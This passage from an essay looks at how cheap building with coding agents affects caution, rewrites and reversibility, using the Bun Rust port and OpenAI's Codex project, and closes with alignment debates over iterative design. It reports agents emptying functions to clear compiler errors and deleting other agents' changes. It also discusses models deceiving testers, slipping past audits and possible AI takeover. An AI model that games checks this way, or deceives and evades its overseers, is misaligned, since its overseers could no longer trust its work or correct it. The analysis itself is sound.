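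The pilot saves the company an average of 20% of the build cost. For a $10 million system, that is $2 million, which is worth the delay. For a $1 million system, it is only $200,000, and the company will skip the pilot. The pilot is not worthwhile for the company if the system costs less than $5 million to build.

If the flaw also cost outsiders $50 million, the pilot would save them $10 million on average, whatever the system costs to build.

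| | Build cost $10 million | Build cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the company avoids, on average | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Cost of delay | $1 million | $1 million |
| Company's net gain from the pilot | $1 million | −$0.8 million |
| Harm that outsiders avoid, on average | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net gain for everyone together | $11 million | $9.2 million |

The flaw is equally likely in both cases and equally dangerous to outsiders. When building was expensive, the company protected outsiders only because it was protecting its own money, and cheap building removes that reason.

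Many programming habits developed because code was expensive to write. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison observes that teams plan, estimate and design at length to make good use of costly programming time, and that a proposed feature used to have to be worth many times its cost. He suggests that when programmers feel something isn't worth building, they should now ask an agent to build it anyway, because at worst they will waste some computing. That is reasonable for an experiment that nobody else will use. But requiring features to justify their cost also kept many of them from reaching users, including some whose risks nobody had examined.

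Economists have a more general account of why it can pay to wait before doing something irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural land. If people develop it now, they cannot undo the decision when they later discover what the land was worth. If they wait, they can decide after learning more. The value of being able to do so is known as quasi-option value, or simply option value. It is the difference between the expected result of choosing after the uncertainty is gone and the expected result of the best choice made now:

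option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are the future benefits of developing and preserving the land, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This difference is never negative, since someone who knows more can always make the same choice as before. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax that a planner who ignored the prospect of learning would have to place on development in order to decide correctly. They also stress that it doesn't forbid irreversible actions. If the benefits of going ahead are large enough, people should still do so.

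A company that has to sink money into a project has the same kind of option. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that postponing an investment is mathematically equivalent to postponing the development of land. Suppose a product will earn either $12 million or $4 million, with equal probability, and waiting a year would reveal which. For simplicity, the example ignores the income lost during that year.

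If the product costs $7 million to build, the company earns $1 million on average by building now. If it waits, it will build only after good news, and its average gain is half of $5 million, or $2.5 million. Waiting is therefore worth $1.5 million. If the product costs $1 million to build, waiting is worth nothing, because the company would build after good or bad news and so gains $7 million on average whether or not it waits.

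Cheaper building does not reduce a product's irreversible effects on other people. If the product will do lasting damage to a river, or gather private data that nobody can make secret again, society has as much reason to wait as before. But cheap building removes the company's own reason to wait, which used to benefit the public as well.

Expense held back harmful products, but it also held back useful ones, and the testing and repairs that would have made the harmful ones safer. The pilot example assumes that a flaw forces the company to rebuild, but a company that had spent $10 million might leave a flawed system in place instead of paying again. Collingridge considered the need for heavy capital investment a drawback in a technology for much the same reason.

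The company may also have to pay for some of the harm it does to others. With a build cost of $1 million, it would run the pilot if it expected to bear more than 8% of the outsiders' losses, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. The accidental brake matters most where the people harmed have no practical way to make the company pay.

The result also depends on the pilot staying slow. If agents helped the company set up and finish the pilot faster, so that the delay cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, the pilot would again be worth running, even at the lower build cost.

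Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by building something. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but how much development depends on how soon there is little left to learn. If a few wells provide all the information, there is no need to drill hundreds to get it. The same is often true of software, and a team that can build a pilot cheaply has more chances to learn on a small scale. But a pilot will not reveal the faults that appear only when very large numbers of people use a system.

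The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that waiting gains nothing if no new information will arrive, and that damage may continue in the meantime, as when governments postpone action on climate change. There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. So the theory gives good reason to expect that cheap building weakens a private motive for caution, but it doesn't show how strong that motive was.

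### Replacing code that years of use have tested

The largest step a team can take with a program is to replace it. Coding agents make this easier, and they may also make it more tempting. *The Genie Eats The Seed Corn*, a programmer's account of working with a coding agent, describes an agent that kept adding features without tidying the code, such as by adding another twenty lines to an already enormous function. The program became so tangled that the agent could work for hours on the next feature and still get it wrong. The programmer then had to improve the design by hand or start again, and had already started again several times. Telling the agent only what it needed to know for the next step seemed to help, because it stopped going beyond that step.

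Growing maintenance work also pushes teams toward larger steps. *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* uses illustrative numbers to model a team that, for every month spent writing code, spends ten days maintaining that code in the following year and five days in each year after that. The team adopts agents after three years and doubles its output. If each unit of new code takes as much time to maintain as the old code, the extra maintenance cancels the gain after 19 months. If it takes twice as much, the gain lasts about five months. The essay lists a complete rewrite among the ways that overburdened teams have hidden their maintenance burden.

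The best-known argument against such rewrites is Joel on Software's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), by the programmer Joel Spolsky. The browser company Netscape had decided to rewrite its program from scratch, and went almost three years without a major release while its market share collapsed. Spolsky thought programmers were usually wrong to regard old code as a mess, because the strange lines that made a simple function two pages long were often bug fixes. One might handle a computer that was low on memory, another a user who pulled out a floppy disk while the program was reading it.

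Each of those bugs took weeks of real use to find, even if the fix was only a couple of characters. A team that throws away the code also loses the results of that use. Agents have weakened the other part of Spolsky's case, which was that a rewrite takes years and gives competitors time to catch up. *What's in a codebase?* (2026) accepts that a team could now rewrite its program every week. But faster coding does not make users encounter rare faults any sooner.

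Suppose a new program has 100 rare faults, each of which takes an average of one year of use to appear, and the team fixes each fault when it appears. After t years, a fraction e⁻ᵗ of the faults remains. After five years, less than 1% remain, so users of the five-year-old program should meet fewer than one of these faults in the following year.

Another team has an agent rewrite its program from scratch every month, and each version has 100 new rare faults. Users run into about eight of them, and the team repairs those. The next rewrite then discards the eight repairs along with the other 92 faults. Users therefore keep running into about 96 faults a year for as long as the team keeps rewriting. Each version may be as good as the old program was when it was new, but none is used long enough to improve much.

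*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that code from an agent, like code from a person, gains value once people have reviewed it, corrected it and used it under real conditions. In the essay's example, a developer spends a week guiding an agent towards the right behaviour. If another agent rewrites that part of the program six months later, the guidance is lost, even if the new code looks better.

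Users also come to depend on behavior that the developers never promised, such as the order in which a program lists its data. Programmers call this Hyrum's Law. A replacement can therefore meet every written requirement and still break other people's software that relied on the old behavior.

A team can avoid some of this loss by turning each repair into an automated test that every later version must pass. *What's in a codebase?* cites the programs vinext and chardet as demonstrations that an agent can rewrite software if it has exhaustive tests. If every repair had a test, the team in the illustration would not have to discover the same faults twice, although new code could still contain new faults.

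Few programs have tests that thorough. According to the essay, tests make up 99.8% of the code of SQLite, a widely used database program. The essay also describes how Anthropic had an agent write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for several kinds of computer, a considerable achievement, but it was slow and unlikely to compile much else.

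Agents could in principle replace some real use by acting as users. *What's in a codebase?* reports a failed attempt to do this for a tutoring program. The AI models that played the students pretended not to understand things, but they never had the same difficulties as real students. Some real students didn't know that a slash could mean division, because their printed homework had always used the ÷ sign. A better model might play a more convincing student, but developers would still need real students to find out whether it had missed anything.

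Spolsky's argument applies to replacing a whole program. He thought programmers could safely discard last week's experiment, rewrite a slow part, or reorganise a large program piece by piece while keeping the code that worked. Coding agents can do all of these too. A program that few people have used also holds little of the knowledge he wanted to protect, so its developers lose much less by starting again.

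## The view that cheap building makes mistakes easier to undo

Some programmers now think they can reverse even decisions that used to last the life of a project, because agents can rebuild everything that depended on them. If they are right, the first choice matters less than it did, because people can try something, see how well it works and replace it, as advocates of small steps have long wanted.

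### Choices that used to be final

In a 2016 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Jeff Bezos compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and reversible ones to two-way doors. He thought the few irreversible decisions should be made slowly, but that most decisions were reversible and large companies wasted time by treating them as irreversible. People who welcome cheap building think many decisions that were once irreversible are now reversible because of coding agents.

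For example, a team that regrets its choice of programming language has to rewrite the whole program, so few teams used to switch. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used agents to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to another, Rust. He writes that for a project like his the choice of language had until very recently been a "one-way decision". Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, thought Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, and that its developers could drop Rust too once it stopped being useful (quoted in Willison, 2026).

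Bun's developers could always have reversed the choice of Zig by rewriting Bun by hand. Sumner estimates that this would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or security problems, and he says they would never have done it. With agents, the rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost had fallen.

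### A million lines with few blocking checks

If mistakes are easy to correct, a team may also have less reason to check each change before accepting it. OpenAI has tried this on a working product. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an internal program for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers started from scratch in late August 2025. Five months later, the program had about a million lines, and the team had grown to seven people and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

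Human review of pull requests was optional. Agents reviewed one another's work and often merged their own. Few checks could block a merge, and when a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it later instead of delaying the change. Lopopolo explains that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced much less.

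His reasoning fits in one line. Let p be the chance that a change has a fault, F the cost of fixing the fault after the merge, H the harm it does in the meantime, and W the cost of holding the change for a check that would have caught it. Merging at once is cheaper if

p(F + H) < W.

Suppose that one change in twenty has a fault and that checking a change takes a person half an hour. If a fix takes 20 hours by hand, skipping the check adds an average of one hour of repair per change, so the check is worth doing. If an agent does most of the repair and a person spends only one hour on it, the average falls to three minutes and the check is no longer worth doing. This assumes the faults do no harm. If a typical fault does more harm than the loss of nine hours of work, the check becomes worthwhile again.

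At OpenAI the harm was probably small. The program was a beta with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who could presumably put up with a broken feature for a day.

The team also checked more than the phrase "few blocking checks" suggests. Codex could start a separate copy of the program for each change, with its own logs, and use it through a browser. It could reproduce a bug and record a video of the failure, then fix the bug and record a second video of the program working. Automatic rules controlled which parts of the program could depend on which others. Setting this up took time, and early progress was slower than the team had expected. Lopopolo warns other teams not to assume they would get the same results without similar effort.

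Codex copied patterns from the existing code, including bad ones, so some mistakes spread through the program before anyone corrected them. The engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up the code, but could not keep pace. They then wrote their standards down as mechanical rules and set background agents to check regularly for violations. The agents proposed small repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Corrections stayed easy because the team made them small and frequent, and caught bad patterns within a day instead of letting them spread for weeks.

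The average pull request added about 670 lines of lasting code, so this team built something very large out of fairly modest changes. That is good evidence that cheap building and small steps can go together, but weaker evidence that the team was right to drop the checks. OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo gives no count of the faults that reached users and no comparison with a team that kept its checks. He also says that nobody yet knows whether a program built entirely by agents stays coherent over years, which a five-month project is too short to show.

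### How Bun changed languages

Bun is a harder test, because other people's products depend on it. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner. He did much of the rewrite with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, so he is describing his employer's product as well as his own.

He wanted to leave Zig because it relies on programmers to release memory by hand. Bun's developers sometimes forgot to or did it twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

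Before any agent wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

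After the trial, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448 files. Two minutes later they were disrupting one another's work, because several were running commands that put aside or erased uncommitted changes. He banned those commands and started again. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once and producing about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code ran at first. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, but some made errors disappear by emptying the functions that caused them. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and within hours the agents stopped emptying functions.

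He had considered translating Bun a piece at a time but decided against it. A gradual port needs temporary code to connect the finished parts to the old ones, and he had found in an earlier port that doing everything at once worked better. The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the merge added more than a million lines.

No person could have read all the new code, so Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. He also read a good deal of the code beside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they ran unchanged on both versions, and they made over a million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May 2026, when every test passed on all six kinds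 of computer.

He was not yet confident enough to release it. The new version reached people in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could now be running the Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Sumner merges the port | People who install canary builds, which are early versions for volunteers |
| 17 June | Claude Code switches to it | Users of Claude Code, most of whom had not asked for it |
| 20 August | Bun 1.4 becomes the first stable version in Rust | Anyone who installs or upgrades Bun |

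Some of the volunteers tested the new version carefully. Prisma, a database software company, ran the same script on both versions. The old version passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions and kept growing until the system stopped it. The new version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions. When Claude Code switched to the new version, it started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner reports that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

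### What the tests missed

By July the port was known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and Sumner's team had fixed all of them. Several of these regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, the Zig program updated a list inside a check that ran in every version. The equivalent Rust check runs only in the version developers use for testing, so the list was never updated in the version users received. Elsewhere, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded.

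In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests with a million lines that nobody had reviewed, when those tests had missed so many bugs in the old code. The objection is obvious and fair, though Kelley also has a stake because he created Zig.

Testing was easier during the port because the tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, even where the old one had bugs. The translation was also nearly line by line, so it preserved many of the odd little fixes that Spolsky feared a rewrite would lose. But the tests could not detect changes in behaviour they didn't cover, which is how the 19 regressions got through. Kelley is right that passing the tests did not make the new code safe to release to everyone.

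More problems appeared after the stable release. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), published two weeks later, lists 202 fixed issues and labels at least 15 of them as regressions in version 1.4.0. It is hard to say how many of the 15 came from the port because, according to *Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026), version 1.4.0 also included image processing, browser automation, scheduled jobs and fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.

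### Why both sides can claim Bun

Sumner reversed a decision he had made five years earlier, and he began the port as a week-long experiment that he did not expect to work. If it had failed, he could have deleted it and kept the Zig version. He tried three files first, made thousands of small commits and released the result in stages. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on these grounds, as careful engineering multiplied by AI. Willison (2026), in a comment also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, thinks that agents have changed the calculation behind Spolsky's old rule against rewrites.

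People who expect cheap building to make steps larger can point to the plan that Sumner dropped. Before the port, his team had intended to reduce memory errors gradually by adding safer ways of handling memory to the Zig code. Cheap building let him replace that series of small changes with a single enormous one. Sumner had announced Bun 1.4 for 7 July, but it arrived six weeks late. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, complains that the wait since the last stable version was the longest since 2022. He also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. The release grew too, and users received the port mixed with months of other changes, as one would expect from the batch-size formula when output rises faster than a team can release it.

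The two sides are describing different parts of the process. Sumner took small steps while building, then made one very large change to the code, then exposed users to it gradually. The gradual exposure matters most for safety, and the record on it is fairly good, although Claude Code's users were an unusually large group for the second stage. The case also shows that a team can undo an old decision with little effort when it has a working program to copy and tests that don't depend on how that program works inside.

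Many projects have neither. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks a similar project would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will turn out. The programmer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks critics overstate how much it mattered that the agents had an old program to compare against. In his view, a team that builds a good enough verification system can get the same results on other complex software. He may be right, but specifying correct behaviour that completely is already much of the difficult work.

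The price of a rewrite also depends on whether it includes the work left after the initial translation. A commenter in a forum discussion of Kelley's essay, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argued that the $165,000 had not yet bought a proper Rust program, because the agents had produced a literal translation that someone still had to turn into normal Rust. Sumner agrees that this work remains. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was in sections where the compiler does not enforce its usual memory guarantees, and he planned to reduce that share gradually.

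Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* describes a similar reversal at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare had relied for 18 months on a workaround to run Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. A company would normally have kept the workaround because a rewrite would have cost too much, but Cloudflare had agents rebuild the tool.

### Rockets that SpaceX could afford to lose

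Hardware engineers can use cheap prototypes in the same way. SpaceX made early versions of its Starship rocket from stainless steel, which was far cheaper than the carbon fibre it first planned to use, and assembled them largely outdoors in Texas. It then flew them without a crew and expected to lose some.

In December 2020 a SpaceX prototype rocket climbed to about 12 kilometres and turned over as planned, but it hit the ground too fast because low pressure in a small fuel tank had left its engines short of fuel. The next one crashed in February when an engine failed to restart. In March a third landed but exploded minutes later, and a fourth blew up before it reached the ground. SpaceX had abandoned three partly built rockets to move to an improved design, and a rocket of that design landed intact in May 2021.

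The engineers learned something from each loss, including that a repair can cause a new failure. After the December crash, they used helium to maintain pressure in the small tank. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the March rocket had probably lost thrust because some of the helium got into an engine. A company that could afford only one prototype would have had to find both problems through analysis before the flight.

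SpaceX could replace the rockets, but a larger launch in April 2023 also damaged the surrounding area. The engines tore up the concrete under the launch pad. The US Fish and Wildlife Service reported that the launch had thrown chunks of it thousands of feet and started a fire that burned 3.5 acres of a state park. In January 2025 another Starship broke up over the Caribbean, and airliners had to change course to avoid the debris. SpaceX had its next rocket ready within weeks, but that didn't protect the people under the flight path of the previous one.

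### Undoing code and undoing its effects

The main objection to this view is that a rewrite, like a rollback, repairs little besides the code. For example, Bun 1.4.1 fixed a bug that could store the wrong time in MySQL, a common type of database, if the connection used a time zone other than UTC. The new version stores the right time, but it does not correct the wrong times already in people's databases. To correct those, a company has to know which version of Bun wrote each entry and which time zone the connection used. An agent could write the repair program in minutes, but it could not recover that information if nobody had kept it. Correcting the entries also would not help a patient who had already missed a medical appointment because of a wrong time.

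Leaked data is worse. Gergely's newsletter also reported that the command-line tool for Grok, xAI's AI model, had uploaded users' local files to the cloud. Programmers can remove the upload code in an afternoon, but anyone who has read the files will still know what was in them.

Users also change what they do to suit the new version. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese programmer's account of moving to Bun 1.4, lists four things that broke. In one, a program began to receive only part of its data, because a command that used to return everything waiting now returned one piece at a time. The repairs were simple, but each user had to find and make them. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that Trigger.dev, a company that runs other people's code, had moved to Bun 1.4.4 by the end of October and set a date for retiring its old Bun version.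 If Bun's developers took Hashimoto's advice and threw out Rust, they might need only two weeks, but many of their users would have to adapt again. Collingridge described the same process with cars and towns, and with Bun it took about ten weeks.

People who hold the optimistic view can reasonably reply that quick repairs limit the harm from a fault as well as the cost of fixing it. The reduction in harm depends on how soon someone notices the fault. Suppose a fault harms users at a steady rate until the team repairs it, and agents cut the repair time from five days to one hour. If people notice the fault an hour after release, the total harm falls by about 98%. If they take 30 days, it falls by only about 14%, because most of the harm happens before the repair begins.

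Cheap building can also make effects easier to reverse if a team prepares before the release. Agents can write the code that backs up a database, records which version made each entry, or keeps the old program running beside the new one until people trust the new one. With those records, the company with the wrong times could correct them in an afternoon. Few teams used to think such precautions were worth the labour for a minor change, but they now take much less work. They help repair bad records or a broken service, but not a leaked file, because the copy is on a computer the team doesn't control.

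## The view that iteration cannot guard against the worst errors

An agent that can repair a program in an hour doesn't help if nobody knows the program is broken. Those who hold the third view worry less about the size of each step than about whether anyone can tell that a step has gone wrong, and whether people will still be able to take another. Most of them have written about AI alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want.

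### The executive's dashboard

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI researcher John Wentworth accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields. If it also works for alignment, he expects people to survive powerful AI, because they will see the problems and fix them. He therefore thinks anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should focus on situations where trial and error fails. This is reasonable advice about what to study, but it does not show that those situations are likely.

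Two ways iteration could fail were already well known. An AI's abilities might jump suddenly, or an AI might behave well to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth thinks other failures are more certain and require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before, and the product gets worse over time because nobody sees what is wrong with it. This can happen without any developer intending it, because developers earn the same bonus for hiding an error as for fixing it, and hiding it is usually easier. The agents that emptied functions while translating Bun did much the same, and an engineer who watched only the number of compiler errors would have seen steady progress.

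Wentworth mainly criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and the raters can notice 80 of them. Once training removes those 80, the raters see nothing wrong and have no reason to continue, though the 20 flaws they can't notice remain. Training may also add more flaws that they can't notice, because it rewards any answer that looks right to the raters, including one that misleads them.

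Organisations have always hidden problems from themselves, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that twentieth-century technology was rarely powerful enough to kill everyone. That is a fair point about extinction, but it also implies that many hidden problems have surfaced in disasters that people survived and could learn from.

### Not knowing what to look for

In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans. The owner never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, which it could. Building and safely running a thousand generators would not have prompted the owner to ask.

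An AI could point out the danger, but people might not be able to tell whether it was right. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser told him the powder would explode and another told him the enemy was performing a ceremony to see distant places, he wouldn't know enough chemistry to judge between them.

The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo shows that experts can be in the lord's position too. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the forms of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The full-scale test revealed their error, but it also exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

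Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned the people who breathed the fumes. He argues that only a test lasting decades, on a large population, could have revealed the harm. The history weakens his example, because there was an early failure to learn from. Five workers died making the additive at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and people explained the deaths away, even though public health experts warned about the exhaust the following year.

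His last difficulty, which he takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that people get what they measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because a campaign that persuaded Bob by fooling him would look just as successful.

### One critical try

Some errors are easy to see but leave nobody able to correct them. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of a list he published in 2022, starts from the premise that some future AI will be able to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He argues that nobody can safely test an alignment method on such a system, so developers will have to rely on what they learned from weaker ones. If the method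 fails on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, they cannot try again.

The behavior of the weaker systems may also be misleading, because they have no real chance of taking over. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone considering making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there only because the townspeople can still throw him out.

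In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem posed by artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, to space travel. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could correct some mistakes after launch. In 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive corrections, including one for that mistake. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

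These are good examples of how a correction can fail, but Yudkowsky chose them from among the failures. Viking 1 had landed safely and worked for six years before the bad update. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, similarly complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the book leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that there is also a time limit. He supposes that two years after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a careful developer cannot keep practising on weak systems indefinitely. He thinks that having a deadline or having only one try would each be enough to put humanity in great danger, and that humanity faces both.

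OpenAI has said that it learns about safety partly by releasing successive systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), which represents only its author's views, objects that OpenAI is reassured by the prospect of "continuous" progress while also predicting that AI will soon change the world more than the last five centuries did. Progress can be continuous and still be too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. The essay also argues that scientists who think an experiment may well kill everyone have no duty to run it to find out, and that a company building something so dangerous should have to show that it is safe.

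The point about speed is sound, but the essay is less fair in accusing OpenAI of treating building frontier models as the only source of evidence. OpenAI had written that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory. The essay also asks OpenAI to wait, but on Yudkowsky's own account waiting helps only if the other developers wait too.

### How much carries over from weaker systems

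Barak answers that developers will get many tries. He expects a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more important work. If the models are developing bad aims, he thinks people will see failures of growing size long before any model could take over. To fool everyone, a model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. In the discussion below Barak's essay, Yudkowsky replied that even if the change is gradual, people still have to get from the stage where they can learn from failure to the stage where failure kills them.

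Both can be right, since gradual progress gives people chances to learn, but what they learn still has to work once an AI can win. Barak concedes that people might explain the failures away and find they had "many shots and missed them all". One reader thought this was already happening, with developers patching individual failures without fixing the underlying problem.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must get the critical try right, but denied that they could learn nothing about alignment beforehand. He said they can, for instance, build small models of alignment failures and study deception in systems that are not yet good at it. Yudkowsky denies having said they could learn nothing, and asks whether they can learn enough. In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, the researcher Sam Marks replied that this depends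 on how well developers use the weaker systems, how much time they have with them, and how closely those systems resemble the dangerous ones. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure that resemblance, so they still disagreed about how much developers could learn.

Christiano also conceded that he expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Engineers normally fix a problem because their product won't work until they do, but he expects that commercial failure won't force companies to solve alignment in time. This concession matters more as building gets cheaper.

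Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, pointed out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that people sometimes succeed at something difficult the first time, as with the Moon landing. They do this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing, but an AI that can tell a test from the real thing may behave differently in each.

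Carlsmith also thinks people can avoid some critical tries by making sure that no AI becomes powerful enough to take over alone. It would be harder to stop a group of AIs from taking over together, because people would probably rely on some of those AIs to restrain the others.

### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for reaching an aligned model by trial and error, without first understanding alignment deeply. Developers train a model and audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change the training method and try again. Once a model passes, they release it and keep monitoring it. The plan is for AI at about the level of a human expert, and Anthropic expects the plan's assumptions to start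 failing for systems well beyond that.

Wentworth's executive could object that this is his own scheme with more dashboards. Anthropic answers that about half a dozen good methods would be very hard to evade at once, and that developers should treat the cause of a warning sign, not just remove the sign. It accepts that every retry favours models that happen to slip past the checks. It thinks developers could perhaps repeat the cycle thousands of times with excellent checks, but that a handful of repetitions might be too many with only two or three checks.

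A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a lab retrains until a model passes six tests, each of which catches half of all misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model has a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. In the last column, one in ten misaligned models is instead assumed to have a kind of flaw that none of the tests can detect.

| Chance that each attempt produces an aligned model | Average attempts until one passes (independent tests) | Chance that the passing model is misaligned (independent tests) | Same, with a shared blind spot |
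|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 12% | 51% |
| 1% | 39 | 61% | 92% |

The tests in the first three columns are equally good in every row. A lab that needed 39 attempts should distrust the model that finally passed, because the failures suggest that its training method rarely works. If each attempt were expensive, the lab would probably have given up after a few and looked for a better method. Cheap retraining lets it keep trying until a model passes. To guard against this, Anthropic's plan has developers diagnose each failure and change course if they keep failing in the same way. Diagnosis should improve the odds on the next attempt, but the table doesn't include that improvement.

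Anthropic also wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether the checks catch them. A miss would show that the checks need work, but catching every model would be weaker evidence of safety, because real misalignment may take a form the researchers did not think of.

### A very careful team

The AI safety researcher Max Harms looks for a middle case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI called Yunna, roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her developers have trained her to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction and shutdown, but the training is imperfect. They are extremely cautious, and they read her reasoning, set traps for her, and try to improve her step by step.

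Harms gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception 50%, and confusion about the nature of corrigibility 70%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about an 11% chance of success. He presents these numbers as thinking aloud, and the multiplication assumes that the three dangers are independent. If they tended to occur together, the chance of success under the same estimates could be as high as 30%.

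Wentworth and Harms agree that the attempt would probably fail, but only Wentworth is sure of it. He argues that training can reward Yunna for appearing to search her own mind for bad intentions, but not for actually searching it. Harms compares her to a student of algebra. A teacher can't see into the student's head, but one who sets harder questions, asks for explanations and watches for cheating eventually has good reason to think the student understands. Wentworth thinks people who rely on such indirect signs usually end up measuring something else. Neither offered a test that could settle the disagreement. Even Harms's optimism depends on far more caution than most companies show.

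### How many trials fit before the deadline

One reader of *Irretrievability* used the example of an asteroid heading for Earth to distinguish a critical try from a deadline. If engineers can reach the asteroid early, they can send a mission, see how far it moved the asteroid, and send a better one, and faster building lets them send more missions. But if their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they won't learn whether it works until the asteroid arrives, however quickly they build it.

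Faster building therefore helps only with errors that people can discover in time. If a trial takes *b* months to build and *f* months to produce a result, and the deadline is *T* months away, about *T*/(*b* + *f*) trials fit one after another. Even if building takes no time, at most *T*/*f* trials fit.

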